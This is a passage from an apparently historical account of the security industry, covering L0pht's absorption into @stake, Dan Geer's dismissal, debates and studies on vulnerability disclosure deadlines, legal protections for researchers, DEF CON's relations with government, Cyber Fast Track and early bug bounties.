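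By the time Space Rogue spoke to Poulsen, @stake had dismissed him as well. The investors did not want the word "hacker" attached to the company, so the Hacker News Network became the Security News Network, and Space Rogue, its editor, moved to the marketing department. In June 2000 the company took his laptop and escorted him out. He told Timberg that he still did not know why, or whether any of the others had objected. Grand later said that they had not fought it as a group, and that he had apologized to Space Rogue many times. After the dot-com crash cut into revenue, the chief executive ordered Wysopal to choose another L0pht member to lay off. He picked Brian Oblivion, one of the group's two founders, the day before his son's baptism. Mudge was in the hospital for several days with severe anxiety, and none of his old friends visited. They said they had not known where he was.

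The research that had drawn them to the deal was also scarce. L0pht's veterans still made up most of @stake's internal research staff in August 2001, but Geer described the business as "more risk management than technical security", because customers wanted to see a return on their investment. Grand had a funded hardware laboratory, but the company never worked out how to make money from it. Wysopal came to think the plan may have been impossible from the start, since almost nobody paid for research. Clients pay to learn about their own systems, and although finding a flaw in a product used by millions helps all of them, no single customer has much reason to pay for the search.

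### The dismissal of Dan Geer

On September 24, 2003, Geer and several other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Windows had become so dominant that most of the world's computers shared the same weaknesses, so one attack could spread through nearly all of them. They advised companies to run a mixture of systems, and blamed customers as well as Microsoft, because customers bought Windows without considering alternatives. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, released the report, though the authors said it had not paid them. Geer told reporters on a conference call that he worked for @stake but was giving his own opinion.

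The next day, @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the company's spokeswoman denied Microsoft had applied any pressure. The company also said that it hadn't known about the report until publication and that Geer's last day had been Tuesday, which would mean it had parted with him before it knew about the report. But an unnamed @stake official told *Computerworld* that the report was the reason he left. *More on Dan Geer* (Stormwalker, 2003), a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, copied the passage in which the official said that an officer of the company should have known Microsoft was a client, and that the issue was "ethics and respect for clients", not the report's content.

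Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that the company's statements could not all be true. He was surprised to lose his job over opinions he had often given in speeches and papers while at @stake, and he had understood his role as being "out in front". He said it was "forever impossible to ascertain" whether Microsoft had asked for his dismissal, and that a company that powerful might not need to ask.

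Microsoft also denied any part in it, and no evidence has shown otherwise. But @stake did not need to be told what a large client would dislike. It could also argue that companies let a consultancy see their worst flaws, and may hesitate to do so if one of its executives publicly criticizes a client, even without using anything confidential. By that reasoning, though, a security firm's experts can speak freely only about companies that have not hired it, and the largest vendors can afford to hire many firms.

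Wysopal, by then director of research, spoke for @stake against the report, calling it "a bit one-sided". He said diversity was a sound principle, but flaws in the internet's basic protocols also affected every computer, and nobody had removed those protocols. This is a fair objection, since a company that runs three operating systems has to understand and patch all three. Yet five years earlier, in written answers to the Senate that Wysopal and six others signed, L0pht had made nearly the same argument as Geer. It wrote that if everyone ran one operating system, an enemy could disrupt most business and government computers through a single defect.

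Other researchers took the dismissal as a warning. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the report and sat on @stake's advisory board, said there had been a lot of pressure, even if it "might not have been overt". Geer had asked nine academics to sign, and all had declined. He said they told him it was too hot for their position, and that they enjoyed the free speech that came with tenure but worried about their funding. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who had read drafts, said he didn't sign because he was serving as an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft. He still called for a "huge outcry" and thought that intimidating scientists in this way was dangerous. Geer soon had plenty of job offers, but the episode probably did more to discourage people who were less well regarded.

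### After @stake

Symantec, a much larger security company, announced on September 16, 2004 that it was buying @stake for an undisclosed sum. @stake had 115 employees, and Wysopal was almost the only L0pht member left. In *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake* (Fisher, 2004), former staff said they had left because the company had become too buttoned-down and because they had mixed feelings about working for vendors like Microsoft. Dave Aitel, who had left @stake to start his own firm, said that it had never been the "welcoming little cocoon" people imagined, and that working for Symantec might bring better benefits.

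The members have never agreed on whether they sold out. Wysopal said that the hacker community "thought we were selling out to the Man, which of course we were". Mudge compared L0pht to a garage band that everyone on the block loved, but that needed promoters and a record label to play on a big stage. He hoped that the message, though "a little watered down", would reach "a much larger audience". Grand was the most critical, saying that L0pht had needed to tell the truth about everybody and that at @stake "that didn't last very long".

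Grand seems to be right about @stake itself. Before the merger, the Senate, the *New York Times Magazine* and late-night television had all paid attention to L0pht, and @stake narrowed that audience to clients who paid for silence. Mudge's hope came closer to happening after people left @stake. Window Snyder took what she knew to Microsoft. Katie Moussouris, who joined @stake around 2002 because she missed talking with friends about tools and techniques, later persuaded Microsoft to start paying outsiders who reported flaws. She told Decipher that she could grieve for hacking's lost "purity" and still value the careers that its commercial side had opened to so many people. In 2006 Wysopal and the L0pht programmer Christien Rioux, known as Dildog, founded Veracode, which checks other companies' software for vulnerabilities. Veracode does part of what L0pht had wanted from an independent laboratory,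 though a for-profit company is not quite the disinterested tester the group had asked for.

Mudge had the most varied career of them all. He directed security research at DARPA for three years and also worked at Google. Twitter made him its head of security in 2020 and fired him in January 2022. That summer he filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, alleging that Twitter had misled regulators and its own board about serious security failings. Twitter replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. In September he testified before the Senate again, this time as Peiter Zatko. Since 2010, federal law has let the SEC reward people who report violations and has protected them against retaliation. Geer had no such option, and the law would not have covered him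 anyway, because he had criticized a client's market dominance and had not reported a violation.

A year later, according to a notice on the old L0pht website, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA hired Mudge to work on "security by design", the principle that vendors should build protection into a product from the start. L0pht had asked software companies to do this in its written statement to the Senate in 1998.

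## The fight over publishing vulnerabilities

L0pht's members had built their reputations by publishing vulnerabilities, and in late 2001 Microsoft set out to limit how much anyone published. The computer worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had all spread over the previous year. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the worms' writers criminals but accused security researchers of supplying the "blueprints". Culp used "information anarchy" in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) to mean publishing step-by-step exploits without regard to who might use them.

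### Microsoft's case and Schneier's reply

Culp wrote that each of the five worms attacked a flaw for which someone had already published an exploit, and that some reused the published code and its file names. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year earlier, but few customers had installed them. Culp concluded that full disclosure had neither frightened customers into patching nor helped administrators, as its supporters had promised it would. He argued that administrators could protect a system without knowing how to attack it, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would find "other ways to protect their customers".

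He wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw first and, once a patch existed, to publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He wanted them to withhold only the method of attack.

His evidence was weaker for Code Red. The security company eEye had found the flaw in Microsoft's web server and published an advisory. But Levy (2001) had pointed out that August in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* that the worm broke in by a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye described. It was also based on an earlier worm that targeted another flaw in the same server, one that nobody had publicly explained. Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq for years as Aleph One, was hardly neutral, but anyone could check his claim by comparing the worm with the advisory.

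Brian Martin, a security engineer who worked on a public archive of defaced web pages, had given Culp's side better evidence a year earlier. His article in USENIX's magazine, *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), covered eight vulnerabilities whose exploits came out between January 1999 and August 2000. Average daily defacements tended to be higher in the four weeks after each release than in the two weeks before. After two exploits for Unix programs appeared in the summer of 2000, groups that had specialized in Windows sites began attacking Linux ones. Martin had picked cases that stood out, and defacements were already increasing, so his figures can't show how large the effect was. The magazine's editor added that intruders had entered his own home systems within two hours of another exploit's release, while the fix took four hours.

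Even so, Martin did not conclude that exploits should stay secret. Defacements are easy to count because vandals want people to see them. Hackers who held an unpublished exploit avoided attention, sometimes for up to a year, and Martin thought a dozen such hackers could do more harm than a few dozen vandalized pages.

Bruce Schneier answered Culp in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter* that November (Schneier, 2001). He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, rises as news spreads, and jumps when someone writes a program that lets unskilled people exploit it. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many people do not install it. Schneier called the area under this curve the "window of exposure", and both sides wanted to shrink it. Culp hoped to keep the danger low by limiting what people knew. Schneier wanted to shorten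 the dangerous period, which he hoped to do by making vendors fix flaws faster.

Culp had likened publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie house. Schneier replied that "there actually is a fire", and pointed to how vendors had behaved before Bugtraq. While CERT waited for them, they had no reason to rush, and many flaws stayed open for years. A vendor could deny that a flaw existed if a researcher published only a vague warning, or call it theoretical if he published the details without code. Working code also let customers test a patch, a use that Culp's aspirin comparison leaves out.

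Schneier and Culp were closer than their language suggests. Schneier thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody could easily fix. They disagreed mainly about how vendors behave when nobody can embarrass them. Schneier had the stronger argument there, as Microsoft's early answers about pwdump suggest. But Culp was right that pressure on vendors does not make customers install patches.

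### The hackers who opposed publication

Some hackers also wanted exploits kept secret, for reasons Microsoft would not have shared. In 2001 an anonymous member of the anti-security movement, or antisec, set out a policy on the website Anti Security. The author said hackers should keep an exploit to themselves or a few trusted friends, and never pass on one that somebody else had written. Those who really cared about security could tell the vendor, but nobody else. The author accused people who posted to Bugtraq of wanting "fame and a job", and predicted that thousands of unskilled intruders would use each new exploit before administrators had patched.

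Antisec and Microsoft agreed on that prediction, and Martin's counts gave it some support. In the first case the author imagined, a hacker shared his exploit with only a few people he trusted and told neither the vendor nor the public. The flaw survived for years and did "little or no damage". But that would require everyone who had the exploit to leave it unused and keep it from leaking, and the author admitted that leaks happened far too often.

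By 2002 some people had moved from persuasion to attacks. *White-Hat Hate Crimes on the Rise* (McWilliams, 2002) described a group called el8 that claimed responsibility for breaking into white hats' computers and publishing their email. Mark Loveless, an analyst at the security company BindView, thought el8 held an extreme version of an opinion common among disillusioned hackers, that the commercial industry was "feeding off of white-hat hackers". Eric Hines, whose security firm had been attacked, suspected the motive was that black hats lose exploits they are using when published flaws get patched.

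The two explanations are compatible. Hackers who posted flaws for free supplied material to companies that sold scanners and firewalls, and people who broke into computers had their own reasons for wanting the flaws to remain. Hines expected the attackers to change their minds once they had a mortgage to pay, because they were good at security work.

### The first deadlines

A hacker wrote the most influential early rules. In June 2000, in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, rain forest puppy (2000) told Bugtraq readers that he was tired of vendors complaining they had never had a chance to respond, or citing an "unwritten" standard for how much notice they should get. He had therefore written down the policy he would follow in future, which anyone could copy. Zetter (2001) described him as a Chicago security consultant in his twenties who also wrote tools that helped hackers break into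 systems.

Rain forest puppy (2000) revised his disclosure rules after receiving more than 400 suggestions. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave a vendor five working days to reply to a report. He told vendors who wanted more time that they were not strictly entitled to any. The vendor could take longer to fix the flaw if it sent updates at least every five working days and gave sensible reasons for the delay. If it stopped communicating, the researcher could publish. In return, he expected vendors to credit the researcher. He strongly discouraged researchers from asking for money, because it might look like extortion.

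The rule depended on whether the vendor answered the researcher's emails. A researcher could see that for himself, but he couldn't easily judge whether a repair should take three weeks or three months. The weakness was that a vendor could send polite updates for a year without fixing the flaw.

Microsoft offered a different plan in November 2001. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) reports that five security companies joined it in promising to leave exploit details out of their first advisories and to wait 30 days before publishing more. One of the five was @stake, and the plan's chief architect was L0pht's Chris Wysopal. Members could still share the details during those 30 days with the police, organizations that protected infrastructure, and clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy called the group an "information cartel". He thought its members would keep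 trading details among themselves and would look better to customers because they knew things the public didn't.

He had reason to worry about the sale of early access. Since 2000, CERT had given vendors 45 days before it published a flaw, but as Schneier noted, its paying subscribers learned of flaws immediately. Levy joked that a black hat with a business name, a post office box and $2,500 a year could join the alliance associated with CERT and learn of flaws before most of the public.

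In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey, of the research organization MITRE, tried to turn the compromise into an internet standard. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) required a vendor to acknowledge a report within seven days. The vendor should try to fix the flaw within 30 days, and had to explain why if it could not. After releasing a patch, it could ask the researcher to withhold details for up to 30 more days so that customers had time to install it. Researchers were to extend deadlines for a vendor that acted in good faith, and vendors had to credit any researcher who followed the process. An outside coordinator such as CERT could help settle disputes.

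Both authors knew that withholding details would delay attackers only briefly. They warned vendors that anyone with a patch could infer the flaw from how the program had changed. They also spread the blame for the 2001 worms more widely than Culp had, attributing much of Code Red and Nimda's success to computers running network services their owners did not need.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, never adopted the draft. In March, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the draft's authors had withdrawn it. Christey explained in December that many members of the task force's security group doubted whether a body for technical protocols should rule on human behavior. The 30 days had also annoyed some researchers, who wanted to wait less, and some vendors, who wanted more time. *The Realities of Disclosure* (Morgenstern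 and Parker, 2002) favored the draft but conceded that it had been "only tepidly received". It was more critical of Microsoft's agreement, which bound only the companies that had signed it while everyone else went on publishing as before.

The companies carried on through a consortium called the Organization for Internet Safety. Christey complained that it offered no open discussion. He also worried that White House officials interested in disclosure were forgetting how many flaws were found by amateurs and people outside the United States. The consortium's guidelines kept the 30-day period. Garfinkel (2005), in *Beyond Passport Vulnerabilities*, recalled following them when a company he was involved with found that Windows XP's registration program sent users' passwords over the network without encryption. Microsoft fixed the problem within days and sent a box of warm-up jackets as thanks.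 The case was easy because Microsoft could fix the mistake on its own server, without customers having to install anything.

### Cisco and Michael Lynn

The consortium's members included Internet Security Systems (ISS), whose researcher Michael Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in July 2005. Lynn had found that an attacker could run his own program on a router made by Cisco, whose equipment carried much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that an attack on a Cisco router could do little more than crash it. ISS had told Cisco about the flaw Lynn used, and Cisco had released a fix in April.

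The two companies nevertheless decided to stop the talk. Workers tore Lynn's slides out of the printed conference books. On July 27 Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the presentation anyway, leaving out some of the details an attacker would have needed. Cisco and ISS went to federal court the same day. They argued that he had taken Cisco's code apart illegally and was revealing confidential information. Jennifer Granick, a Stanford lawyer, represented Lynn. The next day he agreed to an injunction that barred him from discussing the material further.

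Cisco's worry was reasonable, because Lynn was describing a technique that might work with future flaws even after this one was patched. But the patch was three months old, and under the draft that Wysopal and Christey had written, a researcher had to wait at most 30 days after a patch before publishing details. Lynn's employer had helped found a consortium to promote such rules, then joined Cisco in suing him. Like Dan Geer two years earlier, Lynn lost a respectable job over something he said in public about a powerful company. The suit did little to protect the secret, because copies of the slides soon circulated online. Juniper, a rival router maker, later hired Lynn.

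### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Critics called him irresponsible. Google's security team replied in July that a vendor could also be irresponsible by leaving a flaw open for months, and suggested 60 days as a reasonable limit for fixing serious flaws in widely used software. Two days later Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" and began calling its policy "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Katie Moussouris, formerly of @stake, helped explain the change. Microsoft still wanted researchers to wait for a patch and set itself no deadline, but it accepted that they might publish earlier if attacks had begun.

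In 2014 Google created Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' products as well as its own. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha". He had a point about that case, since waiting two more days would have done users very little harm. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way. Since 2021, when a vendor has patched a flaw on time, Google has also waited 30 days after the patch to publish technical details.

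By Project Zero's own figures, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Those figures have no comparison group, and vendors were investing more in security anyway, so the deadlines may not have caused the improvement. Few companies could threaten a deadline as credibly as Google, which could afford to fight a lawsuit like the one that silenced Lynn.

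In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each report about a week after sending it to the vendor. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the date the 90 days run out, but doesn't describe the flaw. Google mainly wanted to help companies that build someone else's software into their own products, because they often learn late that they need to pass on a fix. The risk is that a product name and a date also hint at where to look for a flaw, which is how James Chacon used CERT's vague announcements in the 1990s.

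### A worked example

To see the effect of a deadline, suppose a researcher reports a flaw on day 0, the vendor needs 60 days to make a patch, and attackers find the flaw independently on day 40. "Days exposed" is the number of days when attackers know how to use the flaw and no patch exists.

| Policy | Attackers know from | Patch arrives | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, vendor starts at once | Day 40 | Day 60 | 20 |
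| Secrecy, vendor waits for its next release | Day 40 | Day 300 | 260 |
| 90-day deadline | Day 40 | Day 60 | 20 |
| Immediate publication with an exploit | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 |

With a diligent vendor, the deadline achieves no more than secrecy would. It helps by making a wait until day 300 less likely, but it does nothing for users between days 40 and 60, when they are under attack without knowing it. That is why Google gives vendors only seven days when it sees attackers already using a flaw.

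Immediate publication looks worse when the number of attackers is also counted. If one group finds the flaw independently but ten use a published exploit, the 60 days become 600 group-days, compared with 20 under the deadline and 260 under the slow vendor. But publication also lets users defend themselves. If four-fifths of them can switch off the faulty feature on day 0, the 600 falls to the equivalent of 120. That is better than trusting a vendor that stalls but much worse than trusting one that doesn't. Culp and Schneier were in effect arguing over which kind of vendor was more common.

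All four rows end at the patch, but customers who have not installed it remain exposed, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Secrecy can also keep customers from getting a fix. Garfinkel recalled that vendors used to include security fixes in the next release without announcing them, so customers who saw no reason to upgrade never got them.

### What researchers have measured

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public, using combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Publication raised the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one on any given day by nearly two and a half times.

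In the worked example, if that chance is the same every day, an average wait of 60 days would shrink to about 24. Immediate publication would then expose users for 24 days, close to the 20 under the deadline. But with ten groups of attackers, the total would still be 240 group-days, almost as bad as the vendor that waits until day 300. So Schneier was right that publication makes vendors respond faster, but they would have to respond much faster than this to make up for arming more attackers. The estimate is also weakened by the possibility that flaws that become public early differ from the rest in ways that affect how fast a vendor responds.

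In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used records of attacks on decoy computers to study how attackers respond to disclosure. When a vendor announced a flaw and its patch together, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This fits Levy's suspicion that Microsoft's bulletin could have set off Code Red. Releasing a patch also discloses the flaw, so even under the most cautious policy, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch.

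In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether people should look for flaws at all. If a program has so many flaws that attackers and researchers rarely find the same ones, fixing a few hardly slows the attackers, while each announcement endangers everyone who is late to patch. Rescorla used a federal database to test whether people found fewer flaws in particular programs as those programs aged. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for long periods, which would mean that the searching had done little to reduce the number of flaws left.

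Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced each flaw reported in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and 15 versions back to the version that introduced it. About 62 percent of the flaws had been there from the start of the period, and reports of these old flaws declined over time. The decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers also check their code unusually carefully, and reports may have fallen partly because people had lost interest in the older parts. The study still weakens Rescorla's general doubt, because Ozment and Schechter could separate old code from new better than he could with his data. Hunting for flaws can make a program safer, at least if its developers do not add new flaws as fast as old ones are removed.

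Rescorla's argument and the length of any deadline both depend on how often two people find the same flaw. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated this in *Taking Stock* (2017) by looking for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android. They estimated that someone else found 15 to 20 percent of the flaws within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9 percent within 60 days and 20 percent within 90. At that rate, nobody else would have reported about six in seven Android flaws before a 60-day patch, and the attackers who arrive on day 40 in the example are the exception.

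That favors giving vendors some time, but not unlimited time. The estimate covers only people who filed reports. Attackers don't file them, so the real figure is probably higher. All these studies predate AI systems that can search code for vulnerabilities, which could make rediscovery much more common.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers also had to consider whether they could be prosecuted for publishing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, and in July 2001 FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas over a program that unlocked Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer. But Schneier recounted that the cryptographer Niels Ferguson had meanwhile found a flaw in Intel's video encryption and withheld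 the details for fear of prosecution. Intel called the flaw theoretical, and buyers had to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

The law has since become more lenient. Since 2016 an exemption to the copyright act has covered much good-faith security research. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people doing such research. To qualify, someone must test solely to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of product or service safer. A person who finds a flaw in a product to extort the product's owner does not qualify.

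This comes close to a federal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or prosecute people who test in good faith under stated rules. It protects well-meaning intruders, whom the 1986 Act did not exempt. However, the department can withdraw the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies, so Cisco and ISS could bring the same civil suit against Lynn today.

The European Union has placed duties on vendors instead. Since September 11, 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. From December 2027, they will also need a coordinated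 disclosure policy.

European regulators can fine vendors that fail to act, whereas CERT could only wait for them. But dozens of security specialists warned in a 2023 open letter that the reports would give government agencies a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies might steal or governments might use. The final law lets authorities delay passing on sensitive reports in some circumstances, so fewer people see them, but governments still have the information.

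### PHP and cryptography in late 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models and reported them privately, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws then leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against one researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

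The outcome was better than many had feared, but the case shows a weakness in long deadlines. A 90-day wait makes most sense if few other people are likely to find the flaw in that time. When researchers use a commercial AI model to find a flaw, someone else with a similar model may be able to repeat the search, and even a leak that names only the product gives that person a place to start. Limiting access gave the sites some protection while they patched, but a small shop that sells through its website would find that harder to afford.

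OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and messages. Early in December the *New York Times* reported, in a story summarized on Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

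There are good reasons to withhold such findings for a while. Microsoft can send everybody a patch for a flaw in Windows, but thousands of organizations may have built the same cryptographic method into their products, and replacing it can take years. Schneier made an exception in 2001 for critical systems that nobody could easily fix. But outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, just as Intel's customers couldn't check what Ferguson had found.

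The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, organizations that depend on the weakened methods need to know which ones to replace before someone else finds the same flaws. For now, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the government officials they have told can warn those organizations.

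## DEF CON, government recruitment and the sale of vulnerabilities

The people who argued about disclosure on mailing lists also met each summer in Las Vegas. In 1993 Jeff Moss, an 18-year-old who ran a bulletin board as the Dark Tangent, was planning a farewell party there for a Canadian bulletin board network that was closing. The friend who ran the network moved away early, so Moss invited hackers he knew from other boards and called the event DEF CON. *DEF CON* (Colston, 2026) describes the first gathering as 30 people in a hot tub, though other accounts put attendance at about 100. The speakers included Gail Thackeray, an Arizona prosecutor who had worked on Operation Sundevil three years earlier.

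### From "spot the fed" to recruiting booths

Moss assumed that federal agents would come whether or not he invited them, and DEF CON made a game of identifying them. In "spot the fed", anyone who suspected another guest of working for the government could tell the organizers, who brought the suspect on stage for the audience to question. If the suspect turned out to be an agent, the accuser won a T-shirt reading "I spotted the fed" and the agent got one reading "I am the fed". The game also meant that an agent who was caught could stay and talk.

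By the fourth DEF CON, in 1996, some federal agents attended openly. *A Defcon IV trip synopsis* (Reid, 1997) mentions FBI agents who spoke about their new computer crime division and an ex-convict who spoke about counterfeiting documents.

Moss started Black Hat in 1997 for people whose employers would pay for a conference but not for a hackers' party. He charged corporate prices and held it just before DEF CON, so a speaker could address security managers during the week and hackers at the weekend. Microsoft's awkward dinner with Mudge took place at the first Black Hat. In November 2005 the publisher CMP Media bought Black Hat for a reported $14 million, while Moss kept DEF CON. According to Black Hat (2024), that year's opening keynote featured the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and senior officials from its British and European Union counterparts.

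According to The Conversation's *hack the mini bar spot the feds def con is back*, officials first went to DEF CON to watch people who broke into classified networks, and only later to learn techniques and hire. Lim (2011) reported in *Darpa's New 'Fast Track' Okays Hacker Projects in Just Seven Days* that intelligence agencies had been running recruiting booths at security conferences for years. The hackers had changed as well. Dead Addict, who has helped run DEF CON since it began, recalled in *Def con xx twenty years of hacker evolution* that many people at the first one were "bashful and shy" about appearing in public. He had since used his hacking experience to get work at large companies.

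DEF CON now draws around 30,000 people. The most recent, DEF CON 34, ran from August 6 to 9, 2026 at the Las Vegas Convention Center. An early ticket cost $560. DEF CON still takes cash at the door, which keeps attendees' names out of payment records. The program for its public policy track included an event called "Meet the Feds" (Policy @ DEF CON, 2026). *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026) includes a talk given that week by Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department prosecutor, on the long effort to reform US hacking law and improve the department's relations with researchers.

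### An arrest, an appointment and a "time-out"

Relations with the government improved unevenly. In July 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov on his way home from DEF CON, where he had given a talk on the weak protection of electronic books. Adobe, whose complaint had started the case, withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, but Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody before he got bail. Although American hackers could by then expect job offers at the conference, foreign hackers who had embarrassed a software company had reason to wonder whether it was safe to go.

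Moss had made a game of exposing government agents, but in June 2009 Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano swore him in as one of 16 new members of her department's advisory council. The council could only make recommendations, and Moss thought the department wanted an outsider's view.

General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, spoke at DEF CON in July 2012 wearing jeans and a T-shirt. He told the audience that they were "the talent our nation needs to secure cyberspace" and denied that the agency kept files on every American. On a recruiting page for attendees, the NSA wrote that "a few, shall we say, indiscretions" in their past would not automatically rule them out. @stake had been stricter about Mark Abene's past in 2000.

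In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which showed that the agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. On July 10 Moss, who still advised Homeland Security, asked federal employees to take a "time-out" and skip that year's DEF CON. He could not check the badges of people who paid cash, so the request was mostly symbolic. Alexander spoke at Black Hat three weeks later, and some of the audience heckled him. Black Hat's owner sold tickets and booths to companies that did business with the government, and had much less reason to turn him away.

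The break was short, partly because officials and hackers were useful to each other. DEF CON hosted a public test of AI models in 2023, and in 2025 the military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest there for AI systems that find and repair flaws. Recruiters who meet hackers every summer can also learn which ones are good without relying on degrees or résumés. But the NSA both defended American computers and broke into foreign ones, so a hacker who accepted Alexander's invitation could not be sure which of the two they would be helping to do.

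### Cyber Fast Track

Mudge joined DARPA in 2010. He said he was frustrated with the government's handling of computer security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2011*. Applicants for federal research money usually had to write a long proposal and often waited months for an answer. Large contractors had staff to handle this process, but small groups of hackers with day jobs did not. Mudge told ClearanceJobs, in *new dod program seeks hackers cyber hobbyist and others* (2011), that small groups could hardly get research money "without giving up intellectual property" or selling themselves to a company that would gut them.

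His answer was Cyber Fast Track, which he launched at Black Hat in August 2011. It offered small, fixed-price contracts for projects lasting no more than a few months. Applicants filled in a simple template, and DARPA aimed to decide in about ten days. LinuxSecurity's *darpa funds hackers to innovate military tech* gives the target as 20 to 100 projects a year. DARPA awarded seven contracts in the first two months, according to Defense One's *DARPA fast-track program would plug network holes* (2011). That pace would have produced about 42 in a year.

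One winner, Raphael Mudge, described the process. He is a programmer whose real surname is the same as Peiter Zatko's handle. He spent about four days on a proposal with 10 to 15 pages of technical material and submitted it on Friday, October 21, 2011. On November 3 he got a phone call accepting it, and the next day, ten working days after applying, he had a signed one-page contract. He applied as an individual, without a company or a lawyer.

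Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used about $80,000 from the program to study the computers in a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. They could interfere with the brakes and steering using a laptop plugged into the cars. They presented the work at DEF CON in August 2013, a few weeks after Moss had asked federal employees to stay away.

The speed depended on keeping the projects small. DARPA could approve a few months' work in days because it would lose little money if the work failed. The same process would not have suited a large purchase such as a fighter jet. The program also depended on one official whom hackers trusted, Mudge. DARPA's original announcement, *Cyber Fast Track*, set a closing date of August 2012. The agency later extended it, but stopped taking proposals in the spring of 2013, around the time Mudge left for Google.

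### From free reports to bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Unlike a grant, which funds research before anyone knows what it will find, a bounty pays only for results. Netscape offered one for a test version of its web browser in 1995, but few companies copied it. In 2004, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 and a T-shirt for serious flaws.

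Security companies also bought flaws. iDefense started in 2002, and TippingPoint followed in 2005 with its Zero Day Initiative. TippingPoint reported the flaws to vendors and updated its own products to protect its customers before a patch existed. The hacker got money without negotiating with a vendor that might take legal action, and the vendor got the report for free.

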